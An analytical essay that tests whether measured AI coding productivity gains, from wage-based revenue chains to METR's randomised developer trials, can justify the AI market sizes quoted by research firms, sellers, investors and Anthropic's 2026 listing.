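# Do coding productivity gains justify the projected size of the AI market? Software compared with art, music and writing

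## How a productivity gain becomes a market

Generative AI produces text, computer code, images, music or video from an instruction. Its sellers charge by subscription or by use, and they earn far more from programming than from art, music and writing. By July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, together had run-rate revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $100 billion, according to Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They linked Anthropic's lead in making money from models to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

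Hardly anyone disputes that this is a lot of money, but people disagree over whether the gains behind it support the market sizes that sellers and investors quote, which run to trillions of dollars a year. Those figures usually start from the wages of the people whose work AI could do. A test of them has to start there too, then work out how much of the value of a programmer's saved time becomes revenue for AI sellers.

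The same test applies to the creative sector, which here means visual art and design, music, video, and writing for publication or advertising. It excludes office memos, contracts and customer-service replies, although generative AI writes plenty of those, and it also excludes code.

### From wages to revenue

An hour of a programmer's time costs the employer a known sum. If AI frees that hour, the hour is worth roughly that sum, and a sensible buyer will not pay the seller more than that for freeing it. Scaled up to a whole occupation, the reasoning becomes two multiplications:

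wage bill × share of workers using AI × time saving = value created

value created × captured share = revenue that can last

The wage bill is the number of workers times their average pay. The time saving is the share of working time a job no longer takes. Value created is the total gain to everyone, including what the buyer and the workers keep, and the captured share is the part of that value that goes to the AI seller. The first line is only an approximation.

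Daniotti et al. (2026) made an estimate of this form in *Who is using AI to code?* They put US spending on coding labour at $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year and estimated that AI had raised the volume of code contributions by 3.6% by the end of 2024. They multiplied the two to get $23 billion to $38 billion of additional code a year. The 3.6% is an average at the level of AI use they observed, so it combines the share of use and the size of the gain.

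Sellers use the method as well. In a research note on productivity, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. The estimates averaged 1.4 hours, or $55 of labour at US wage rates, and Claude estimated that AI cut the time by 80%. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes a dashboard that estimates a customer's productivity lift and its "annual value". Anthropic chose the formulas, but customers can see them and adjust the inputs.

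Each term in the chain can mislead in its own way.

The wage bill includes pay for work other than coding, and using it to estimate the gain assumes that pay stays at today's level. Daniotti et al. counted only the labour that goes into code, using task surveys and wage statistics for about 900 occupations. Their headline range still leaves out a possible fall in the market price of code, which would save software buyers money and reduce the income of people who write code.

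The share of workers who use AI depends on how use is defined. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. They found that 51.8% had used generative AI for work at some point, but only 37.4% had done so in the previous week. The average time saving of 3.8% applies only to the weekly users, so the saving across the whole workforce is 1.4% (37.4% of 3.8%). The paper's abstract reports 51.8% and 3.8% together, but multiplying them gives 2.0%, which is too high by almost two-fifths.

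Reported time savings are often guesses, and even real savings may not lead to extra work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cited its own early-2025 study, in which people overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers saved and the change in their output, and concluded that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. Workers estimated both figures themselves, and noise in their answers would push the correlation towards zero whatever the true relationship. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that saved hours become extra output. The leisure benefits workers, but their employers pay for the AI.

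The share of value that AI companies capture depends on competition, and it can fall even when the value created does not. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models in November 2026, it cut prices by 20%, which left them 20% below those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described the cut as part of a continuing price war. Buyers are also putting pressure on prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a customer-side chief executive who called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". It also reported a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Such spending counts toward run-rate revenue but is unlikely to recur, which is the reason for the phrase "revenue that can last".

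### Less time and more output

People use "20% faster" loosely, and the chain is sensitive to what they mean. Suppose a job took ten hours and now takes eight. The time saving is 20%. In a 40-hour week the programmer used to finish four such jobs and now finishes five, so output has risen by 25%. In general a time saving s gives an output gain g of

g = s / (1 − s)

and, going the other way, s = g / (1 + g). For small savings the two are nearly equal. For large ones they come apart quickly.

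| Time saving | Output gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

A study that finds programmers "18% faster" could mean two things. Either the job took 18% less time, which raises output per hour by 22%, or programmers did 18% more work per hour, which saves only 15% of their time. On a wage bill of $1 billion, with everybody using the tool, the value of the time saved differs by about $27 million between the two readings.

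The confusion is worse when results are listed together. In its literature review, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites one trial with "56 percent faster task completion" and, in the same sentence, field experiments with 26% more output. If "faster" there means less time, the first result is equivalent to 127% more output and the second to 21% less time, so the results are much further apart than they look.

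The conversion also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they don't. METR (2026) gives an example in a separate note. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (changes to a program, submitted for colleagues to review), each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes, but documents take as long as before. The same work now takes six hours, a time saving of 25% and an output gain of 33%. But the engineer spends the freed time on more pull requests and finishes the day with four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain measured on the new mix is 50%.

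The gain in value is between 33% and 50%, depending on how well an extra pull request makes up for a missing document. METR's illustrative formula, the square root of documents times pull requests, gives 41%. The range widens with a bigger speed-up. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, METR calculates a gain of 67% on the old work, 200% on the new work and 124% in value.

AI sellers see the work people do once they have AI. People bring a chatbot the jobs it does well, including some they wouldn't have done without it. METR calls these extra jobs "Cadillac tasks". METR raised a related objection to Anthropic's economy-wide productivity estimate, which relies on the 80% time saving. It argued that a fivefold speed-up on particular requests may not hold for the whole category of work they come from. Multiplying an occupation's wage bill by 80% would assume that AI speeds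 up every hour of its work as much as it speeds up those requests.

### What programmers pay for

The earliest popular AI tools for programmers offer code completion, suggesting the rest of a line or the next few lines as the programmer types. Chat assistants, which came alongside them, answer questions and draft code on request. A coding agent needs less supervision. From one instruction, it plans a change, writes it, runs and tests it, and tries again when a test fails. The *Agentic Delegation* paper groups completion and chat together as a first generation of tools, and finds that every productivity study it reviewed examined that generation. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot assistant started out in code completion, wrote that agentic use "is becoming the default". Researchers may therefore have measured gains from rather different products than the ones companies now pay for.

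Sellers charge by seat or by token. Billing by seat means a flat monthly fee for each user; GitHub charges companies $19 or $39 per user for Copilot, depending on the plan. Billing by token means charging for the amount of text the model reads and writes, measured in small chunks called tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Writing costs more because the model produces its answer one token at a time, so a 200-token reply takes 200 separate runs, as Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains. At those prices, a session that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $6 ($4 for reading and $2 for writing), before any discount for text the model has already read.

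Agents use tokens much faster than chat does. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a command, Claude Code sends the model another request containing the whole conversation so far. Storing the repeated text reduces the charge for processing it again but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic warns in its cost guidance that one debugging session can use more tokens than a day of chat, and that a team of agents can use about seven times as many as a standard session.

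Flat fees worked badly because some requests used far more computing than others. Until June 2026, a quick question to GitHub Copilot and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and GitHub covered much of the difference in computing costs. It then kept its seat prices but began limiting the usage they included. A $19 seat now comes with $19 of credits, which the user spends by the token, and the customer can buy more when they run out. Plain code completion still uses no credits.

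The change from flat seats to token billing affects how a productivity gain becomes revenue. With a flat fee per seat, a seller's revenue grows only when more workers sign up or the fee goes up. With token billing, it grows with the amount of work people hand over, whether or not that work is useful, so the seller can earn more from a programmer who saves no more time than before.

### A worked example

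A firm with 100 programmers paid $150,000 a year each has a wage bill of $15 million. If 80% of them use AI, those users earn $12 million in total, and saving 20% of their time is worth $2.4 million a year. If the AI seller captures a quarter of that value, it receives $600,000 a year, and the other $1.8 million goes to the firm, its staff and its customers.

The $2.4 million is the value of the hours saved on the old workload, assuming those hours go to something worth what the firm pays for them. If the 80 programmers instead keep their hours and write 25% more code, the value could reach $3 million, but only if the extra code is worth what code used to cost. It will usually be worth less, since the firm was presumably already working on its most useful projects.

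If vendors captured a quarter of the value, they would receive $7,500 a year, or $625 a month, for each programmer using the tool. That is well above what companies were paying in August 2026, when Anthropic's guidance put the average for Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month. For 80 programmers, that average comes to $144,000 to $240,000 a year, or 6% to 10% of the value in the example. Eighty GitHub seats at $19 a month, with no extra usage, would bring in about $18,000 a year, less than 1% of the value.

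Errors in the chain multiply. If each of the three percentages were a quarter smaller, so that 60% of programmers used AI, saved 15% of their time and left the seller just under 19% of the value, revenue would drop from $600,000 to about $253,000. None of those changes would look unreasonable on its own. A market estimate based on all the labour AI could in principle do leaves out these percentages and counts the firm's full $15 million, 25 times what the seller earns in the example. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to quote investors a figure of more than $30 trillion on that basis (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*).

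## Decide which figure has to be justified

The $30 trillion figure is one of several that people call the size of the AI market, and it is among the hardest to defend. Research firms estimate yearly sales in a product category such as "AI code tools", usually in the billions of dollars. Sellers and investors add up wages and get trillions. Company accounts record what customers pay today. Analysts who worry about the cost of data centres calculate how much revenue would repay the investment.

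Figures for the size of the AI market range from under $10 billion to more than $40 trillion, so nobody can say whether productivity gains justify that size without first choosing a figure.

### What research firms count

Parallel's *AI developer tools Market Research Report* (2026), which software compiled from published sources, lists several estimates of the market for coding tools. Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm, put AI code tools at $9.35 billion in 2026 and expected $29.96 billion by 2031. Its competitor MarketsandMarkets put AI code assistants at $8.14 billion in 2025 and expected $127.05 billion by 2032. At the 48.1% yearly growth MarketsandMarkets forecast, its figure would reach about $12 billion in 2026 and $86 billion in 2031, nearly three times what Mordor expects for that year.

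ResearchAndMarkets valued generative AI coding assistants at $25.9 million in 2024 and forecast $97.9 million for 2030. *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack* (Appenzeller and Li, 2025) reports that the code editor start-up Cursor alone had reached a run-rate of $500 million a year by October 2025.

Most of the spread in estimates comes from different definitions of the market. Parallel describes a narrow market of code completion and chat inside the programmer's editor, and a broad one that adds code review, testing, security fixes, documentation, migration of old programs and agents. Research firms also have to decide where to count revenue, because when a customer pays Cursor and Cursor pays a model company for tokens, two companies book revenue from one purchase. Revenue from Claude Code is hard to separate because Anthropic includes it in subscriptions that also cover chat,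 so no invoice shows what the coding part cost.

Sellers' revenue figures suggest that the category estimates are already too low. Anthropic took in $26.3 billion from usage-based billing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. If a little over a third of that came from coding, Anthropic alone took in more from coding in those nine months than Mordor estimates for all sellers in the full year.

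Shinde (2026), in *AI in Art and Creativity Market to hit USD 161.11 billion*, put the 2025 market for creative AI at $16.23 billion, about twice the $8.14 billion for code assistants that year. But Shinde's category covers images, music, writing, video and game assets, and its buyers range from advertising agencies to hobbyists. The list of leading companies includes Midjourney, which sells an image generator, alongside Adobe, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Shinde gives no rule for deciding how much of their revenue comes from art. The forecast dates are also inconsistent, because the headline gives $161 billion by 2034, but growth of 25.8% a year reaches that figure only in 2035, the year in the article's own summary table.

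MarketsandMarkets's own estimates have a similar problem. It valued the broad market for AI assistants at $3.35 billion in 2025, less than half its figure for code assistants alone. Estimates this inconsistent are not a sound basis for deciding whether code or art earns more.

Justifying an estimate of a category's size this year takes only an agreed definition of the category and the sellers' revenue, but justifying a forecast takes more. If the world's roughly 30 million programmers shared the $127 billion that MarketsandMarkets expects in 2032, each would account for about $350 a month. The average Claude Code user cost at most $250 in August 2026, so the forecast requires the average programmer worldwide to cost more than the average Claude Code user did then.

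### Wages as a market

Appenzeller and Li work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and their essay applies the wage method to programming. They multiply about 30 million developers by $100,000 of economic value each and get $3 trillion a year. Both inputs are rough. The estimates they cite for the number of developers run from 27 million to 47 million, which would put the total between $2.7 trillion and $4.7 trillion. They concede that $100,000 is slightly high as a global average.

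They then estimate, from conversations with companies, that a simple coding assistant raises a developer's productivity by about 20%, which would be worth $600 billion a year if every developer used one. From what they call anecdotal evidence, they estimate that the best deployments at least double productivity, adding $3 trillion. So $3 trillion is both their estimate of what programmers produce today and their estimate of what AI would add if all of them doubled their output.

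Doubling output is a time saving of 50%, so if buyers wanted no more software than they get now, the saving would be $1.5 trillion in labour. Reaching $3 trillion requires buyers to want twice as much software and to value the additional software as highly as what they already get. Appenzeller and Li expect the market to expand as software gets cheaper, but that is a weaker assumption than their total requires.

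None of this is revenue, and the essay contains a good argument that sellers will keep little of it. The essay rejects pricing software as a replacement for human labour, because such pricing works in young markets but prices eventually fall towards the cost of serving one more customer.

They also work out what heavy use costs. A developer who makes three requests an hour, each reading 100,000 tokens and writing 10,000, for seven hours a day and 200 days a year, would spend about $10,000 a year at the 2025 prices of Claude Opus 4.1. If all 30 million developers did that, sellers would take in $300 billion, a tenth of the headline figure. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, the same usage costs about $5,000 and the total falls to roughly $150 billion, so a change in price alone can halve the estimate. Developers may well hand over more work as tokens get cheaper, which could push the total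 above $150 billion.

Anthropic reached the $30 trillion figure reported in August 2026 by applying the wage method to office work in general. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* (2026) compared it with the $2.4 trillion that 191 listed American technology companies had in revenue the year before. The market in the expected pitch is more than twelve times that size.

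By October the number had grown. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of the company's prospectus, quotes Anthropic as valuing knowledge workers' output at "more than $40 trillion" in 2025 and defining this as their wages worldwide. The wording is milder than the reported pitch, because Anthropic wrote of the potential to make these workers "meaningfully more productive" but did not claim their pay as possible revenue. Anthropic's prospectus does not narrow the total to the part the company can serve and the part it can expect to win, which Cape Fear Advisors notes is standard.

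Even as a wage bill, $40 trillion looks high. US employers pay about $13 trillion a year in compensation, and high-income knowledge workers receive roughly half, according to *A value investor's framework for AI*, an investment firm's summary of work by Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University. That is about $6.5 trillion, or 20% of US GDP. The same share of world GDP, which Nolan puts at $120 trillion, would be $24 trillion, and poorer countries presumably have fewer such workers. Anthropic is probably using a much broader definition of knowledge work.

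Other companies have stretched the idea as far. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, told investors in May 2026 that its market was $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion came from AI. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post arguing that the AI bubble is about to deflate, attributes $22.7 trillion of that to AI applications for businesses. When Uber went public in 2019, it claimed a $6 trillion market by counting the mileage of every personal car and all public transport. Anthropic is doing something close to this when it counts a lawyer drafting his own letter as part of its market.

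Sellers have a case for measuring their market by labour costs, because an agent that takes an instruction and returns finished code competes with the cost of having a person write it. Older office software helped people do a job, so it competed for a company's software budget. Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC told Nolan that the market for such an agent is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Anthropic's pricing gives this some support, since 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based billing.

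Evidence that whole jobs are moving to agents is thinner. Sacra cites an insurance underwriting process that the consultancy PwC reportedly cut from ten weeks to ten days. Elapsed time includes waiting, though, so the hours of paid work may have fallen by much less.

Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion absurd because it nearly matches US GDP. Anthropic's figure covers workers worldwide, which weakens his comparison. A more serious problem is that sellers could collect the full sum only by charging employers as much for AI as employers now pay people, which would leave employers no reason to switch.

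Competition will lower the price further. Brunicki himself expects industry-specific models that companies build on cheaper open systems to put pressure on Anthropic's share. He thinks professional investors will treat the figure as a kind of mission statement and make their own forecasts from contracts and products, while individual investors are more likely to take it at face value.

Damodaran goes further in his slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). He calls the total addressable market a "gaming tool" in the hands of founders, venture capitalists and bankers, and describes the $22 trillion that bankers estimated for xAI as "more hallucination than estimate". But he doesn't reject the method altogether. He starts from the $65 trillion that listed companies worldwide spent on operating costs in 2025 and subtracts spending on things AI cannot replace, such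 as rubber or wheat, which leaves mostly labour.

Damodaran's estimate of the market's size depends on whether AI stays a tool or replaces workers, and on which income groups, industries and countries it reaches. He estimates less than $1 trillion if AI provides basic productivity tools in a few industries, and more than $10 trillion if it broadly replaces workers around the world. Anyone defending $30 trillion has to explain what his most generous case leaves out.

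### What sellers earn now

Present revenue is the smallest figure to justify and the easiest to check. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025, according to Sacra. In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar put revenue for the whole industry at $110 billion over twelve months and $175 billion a year at June's pace. Damodaran puts current AI revenue at under $250 billion.

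Even these figures depend on how revenue is counted. Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying 28 days of usage revenue by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription revenue. Sacra estimated that this run-rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October, but four times the third quarter's recognised revenue is $68 billion. Growth during the autumn could explain the gap. Anthropic also reports revenue before subtracting the fees that cloud marketplaces keep. It estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue over the nine months.

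The accounts show that customers paid. Whether they keep paying depends on whether the tools are worth the price to them, and we can use the productivity evidence to help judge that.

Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales, about three times the third quarter's pace. Nolan dates this to the end of the decade, which would give Anthropic four years, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, gives a projection of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which would give it two. Either amount would still be less than 1% of the $30 trillion.

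### What the investment requires

In 2024, David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital published "AI's $600B Question", an early and widely copied estimate of the revenue needed to justify spending on AI. He started with the $150 billion a year that the chip maker Nvidia was on course to earn from data centres. He doubled it because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a 50% gross margin. The result was $600 billion a year, and AI companies earned a small fraction of that at the time.

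Spending has grown a great deal since. *Portents Of Doom* quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which expects the five largest cloud companies to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 together. Damodaran counts more than $1.73 trillion in commitments by six companies. According to Wachter and Wachter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, envisions the industry spending trillions of dollars a year on infrastructure. The revenue required may therefore keep rising.

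J.P. Morgan expects $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years and estimates that the industry needs $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. Bain puts the need at $2 trillion. *Portents Of Doom* takes both estimates from Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University.

Although a blog that predicts a crash has a strong incentive to choose alarming figures, J.P. Morgan's lower figure of $650 billion a year looks too low. The post puts hardware at about 60% of the $5 trillion, or $3 trillion. If that hardware lasts five years, replacing it costs $600 billion a year, which leaves only $50 billion for electricity, staff and profit.

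Anthropic must cover its own spending commitments, and reports of their size differ because the company published the figures in stages. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the October filing left the total blank. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) added up seven contracts in the same filing and got $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. The amended filing of 2 November gave the total as about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases.

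Anthropic expects to incur about half of that, $447.5 billion, before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. It owes $69.8 billion in the first twelve months. The rest of the $447.5 billion averages about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, and it made a small operating loss. At the same ratio, it would need about $200 billion of revenue, which is the reported sales target, to come close to breaking even on $116 billion of computing a year. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic would spread the cost of any equipment it buys over several years and will probably sign more contracts. To cover losses, it also has the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit it held at the end of September, and about $79 billion from its share sale.

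Adding the $895 billion to the cloud companies' spending would count some data centres twice. When a cloud company builds a data centre and Anthropic leases it, the building appears as an investment in the cloud company's accounts and as a commitment in Anthropic's.

Share prices imply much larger revenues than the contracts do. Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and more than 40 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. In October 1999, near the height of the dot-com boom, a group of 199 internet stocks was worth $450 billion, about 21 times its sales of $21 billion, according to Nolan. Those companies were losing 30 cents per dollar of sales, though, while Anthropic's operating loss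 in the third quarter was about three cents per dollar of sales.

Damodaran calculated how much annual revenue Anthropic would need to justify a valuation of $2 trillion, the figure rumoured in August. He assumed that investors want a return of 10% a year for the risk, so after ten years the company must be worth $2 trillion × 1.1^10, or about $5.2 trillion. The investment firm that summarised his work infers that he valued a mature company at about 14.5 times its after-tax operating profit, so Anthropic would need a profit of about $360 billion. With a 30% margin after tax, that requires $1.2 trillion of revenue. If the market takes 15 years to mature, the required revenue is nearly $2 trillion.

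The price at listing was a quarter lower, which reduces the ten-year figure to about $0.9 trillion. That is still more than a third of what those 191 listed American technology companies took in together.

Cape Fear Advisors instead estimated what someone buying Anthropic at $2 trillion would earn if revenue after next year grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If next year's revenue is $82 billion, which assumes the third quarter's slowdown continues, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than on US government bonds. If it is $193 billion, which assumes the slowest of the eight growth rates in Anthropic's record, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%. Buying at the lower listing price adds about three percentage points to each return. Anthropic's reported revenue target, which doesn't reach $190 billion until 2028 or later, lies between the two cases.

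Assuming a combined value of $5 trillion and a 20% margin, Damodaran calculated that the industry would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion after ten years or more than $8 trillion after 15. Missing such a target hurts shareholders, but a company can survive it. Anthropic has less flexibility with its suppliers because it must pay for most of the computing it has reserved, whether or not customers use it.

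### The targets

Category estimates are not useful as targets, because changing the definition of a category can move them by more than any productivity gain. The other figures can be tested, though some are much easier to justify than others.

| Figure | Amount per year | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue now, whole industry | about $175 billion | Gains large enough that customers keep paying |
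| Anthropic's reported sales aim for 2028 or 2030 | nearly $200 billion | About three times the third quarter's sales, at prices that cover computing costs |
| Revenue to repay AI infrastructure | $650 billion to $2 trillion | Gains well beyond coding, with sellers keeping a good share |
| Revenue implied by Anthropic's listing price | about $0.9 trillion in ten years | One company earning that much at a 30% after-tax margin |
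| Output of all programmers | $3 trillion | As revenue, AI doing all of their work at today's cost |
| Revenue implied by the value of AI companies | $5 trillion in ten years | Replacement of workers across many occupations |
| Wages of all knowledge workers | $30 trillion to $40 trillion | Employers paying as much for AI as they now pay people |

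## Measure how much AI raises programmers' output

Testing any of those figures requires an estimate of the time AI saves programmers. Published results range from a 19% loss of time to a saving of more than 90%. The tools changed a great deal between studies, and researchers measured different things, such as a two-hour exercise, a month of merged pull requests or programmers' recollections of the previous week.

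The effect of AI on a programmer's output is the difference between what they produce in a week with AI and what they would have produced on the same work that week without it. Researchers can't observe both, so every method has to estimate the output without AI, and each kind of estimate is prone to different errors.

### Choose the evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers pick at random who uses AI, or which tasks they use it on. With enough people and tasks, the two groups differ only in whether they use AI, so a trial is the best way to find out whether AI caused a change. But trials are slow and expensive, and most are small. They often test tools that people have since stopped using, and they need programmers who will agree to work without AI.

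Staggered roll-out studies look at companies whose programmers start using an AI tool in different months. Researchers use a method called difference-in-differences: they measure how much each person's output changes after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues who hadn't started. These studies can cover thousands of people doing their real jobs. Their estimates are misleading if the keenest programmers start first, or if people start just as they take on a busy project. The studies usually measure output in merged pull requests (code changes the team has accepted), which can be anything from a one-line fix to a week's work.

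Activity logs, such as transcripts of sessions with an agent, show in detail what people did with AI. They include no period without AI for comparison, so someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Logs of AI sessions also leave out the work people chose to do by hand.

Asking programmers is the cheapest method and can cover questions the others can't, such as whether the extra work was worth doing, but their answers are guesses.

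The wage formula uses the average saving over a programmer's whole paid week. A roll-out study comes closest to measuring this because it counts what each person finished in a week that also included meetings and email. A trial of single tasks isolates AI's effect better, but only on those tasks. If AI halves the time spent on coding tasks that fill 40% of the week, it saves 20% of the week.

### The early trials

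The most repeated figure comes from a single exercise in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Programmers were asked to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those who had GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool, finished 55.8% faster than the rest. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that GitHub's own researchers measured this on 95 developers, and that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain.

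*Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) restates this 55.8% cut in time as a 55.8% productivity increase, which is less than half the actual gain in output.

Cui et al. tested Copilot on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers in field experiments at three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, a time saving of 21%, and less experienced developers gained more. Results varied considerably between companies. In an earlier analysis by the same team, which Li and colleagues cite, weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Other researchers class that earlier result as no significant change, so the 26% depends heavily on pooling the three companies.

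The field experiments used real work instead of an exercise, and they measured tasks finished instead of minutes spent on a task. Neither change by itself explains why the gain shrank so much, but a programmer who writes a small web server from scratch has no existing code to understand and no colleagues to satisfy. The text that models learn from also contains many small web servers.

### Slower, and convinced they were faster

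METR's researchers designed their trial to avoid an invented task and a flexible measure of output (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (programs whose code anyone may read and improve). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

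Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Because the tasks were already defined, nobody could raise the measured gain by splitting a job into several small ones. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

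The measure was the average time on tasks with AI allowed, divided by the average time on tasks without it, minus one, so −50% would mean that AI halved the time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation, of +2% to +39%.

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The economists METR surveyed predicted a 39% cut, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

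Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and considered 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, found evidence against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. Many of the likely causes were specific to the setting, where programmers who knew the code very well worked to strict standards that AI code often didn't meet. The researchers warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere.

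The sample is small, and the bottom of the interval is close to zero. Programmers reported their own working times, and the labelled recordings cover only 29% of the hours, so timekeeping errors could affect the result. METR also asked for tasks of no more than two hours, or longer ones split into pieces, so the study doesn't cover the long jobs that people now hand to agents. Fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before.

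Subtracting the 39-percentage-point gap between belief and measurement from every self-reported gain doesn't work, because people err in both directions. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* that the programmers in the Copilot exercise underestimated their gain. Those programmers had a task that suited the tool, while most of METR's participants did not. People may guess a moderate improvement whatever the actual effect, though two trials can't establish that.

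### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with better agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It kept the coin flip but cut the pay to $50 an hour. Ten programmers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

AI reduced the time returning programmers spent on a task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the number of programmers, is a time saving of about 6%.

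METR believes these figures are too low because the tasks and people missing from the trial differ from those in it (a selection effect). Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, so the true saving is 28%. Before the trial, the programmer has to decide which tasks to submit, knowing that a coin flip will determine whether AI is allowed on each. Doing one of the seven without AI takes an extra hour, but doing one of the three without it takes an extra seven. So the programmer submits the seven and does the other three outside the trial with AI. The trial then measures a saving of 10%, even though the coin flips are fair.

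Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial also reports holding back work that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

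The same thing happens with the programmers themselves. Those who expect AI to save them a lot of time have the most to lose by agreeing to do half of the work without it, and more of them declined to take part than in the first trial. METR thinks higher expectations were the main reason, but that the pay cut also contributed.

Even when a coin flip decides which tasks allow AI, participants can bias the results by choosing which tasks to finish. Some were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the remaining tasks without AI would look quick, making AI look less useful by comparison. Agents also made time harder to measure, because programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

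METR judged that selection affected a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the error, but it didn't estimate how large the error was. Assuming the 6% average is correct for the work inside the trial and AI would have halved the time on the work left out, the true saving would be about 10% if the missing work made up a tenth of the hours, 17% if it made up a quarter, and 21% if it made up a third. These savings are well above the published figures but far below the gains that enthusiasts describe.

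Better agents make this problem worse, since each improvement gives programmers another reason to decline to work without AI. In November 2026, METR piloted one way around it that let everyone keep using AI. It gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Such a trial measures only how much the newer model adds to the older one, and a buyer also wants to know how much the older one adds over working without AI.

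### Companies that adopted agents

Roll-out studies compare programmers who have started using AI with colleagues who haven't yet, so nobody has to give it up. The best recent ones come from early 2026, when large companies were giving their programmers agents that run from the command line (a window for typing instructions to the computer).

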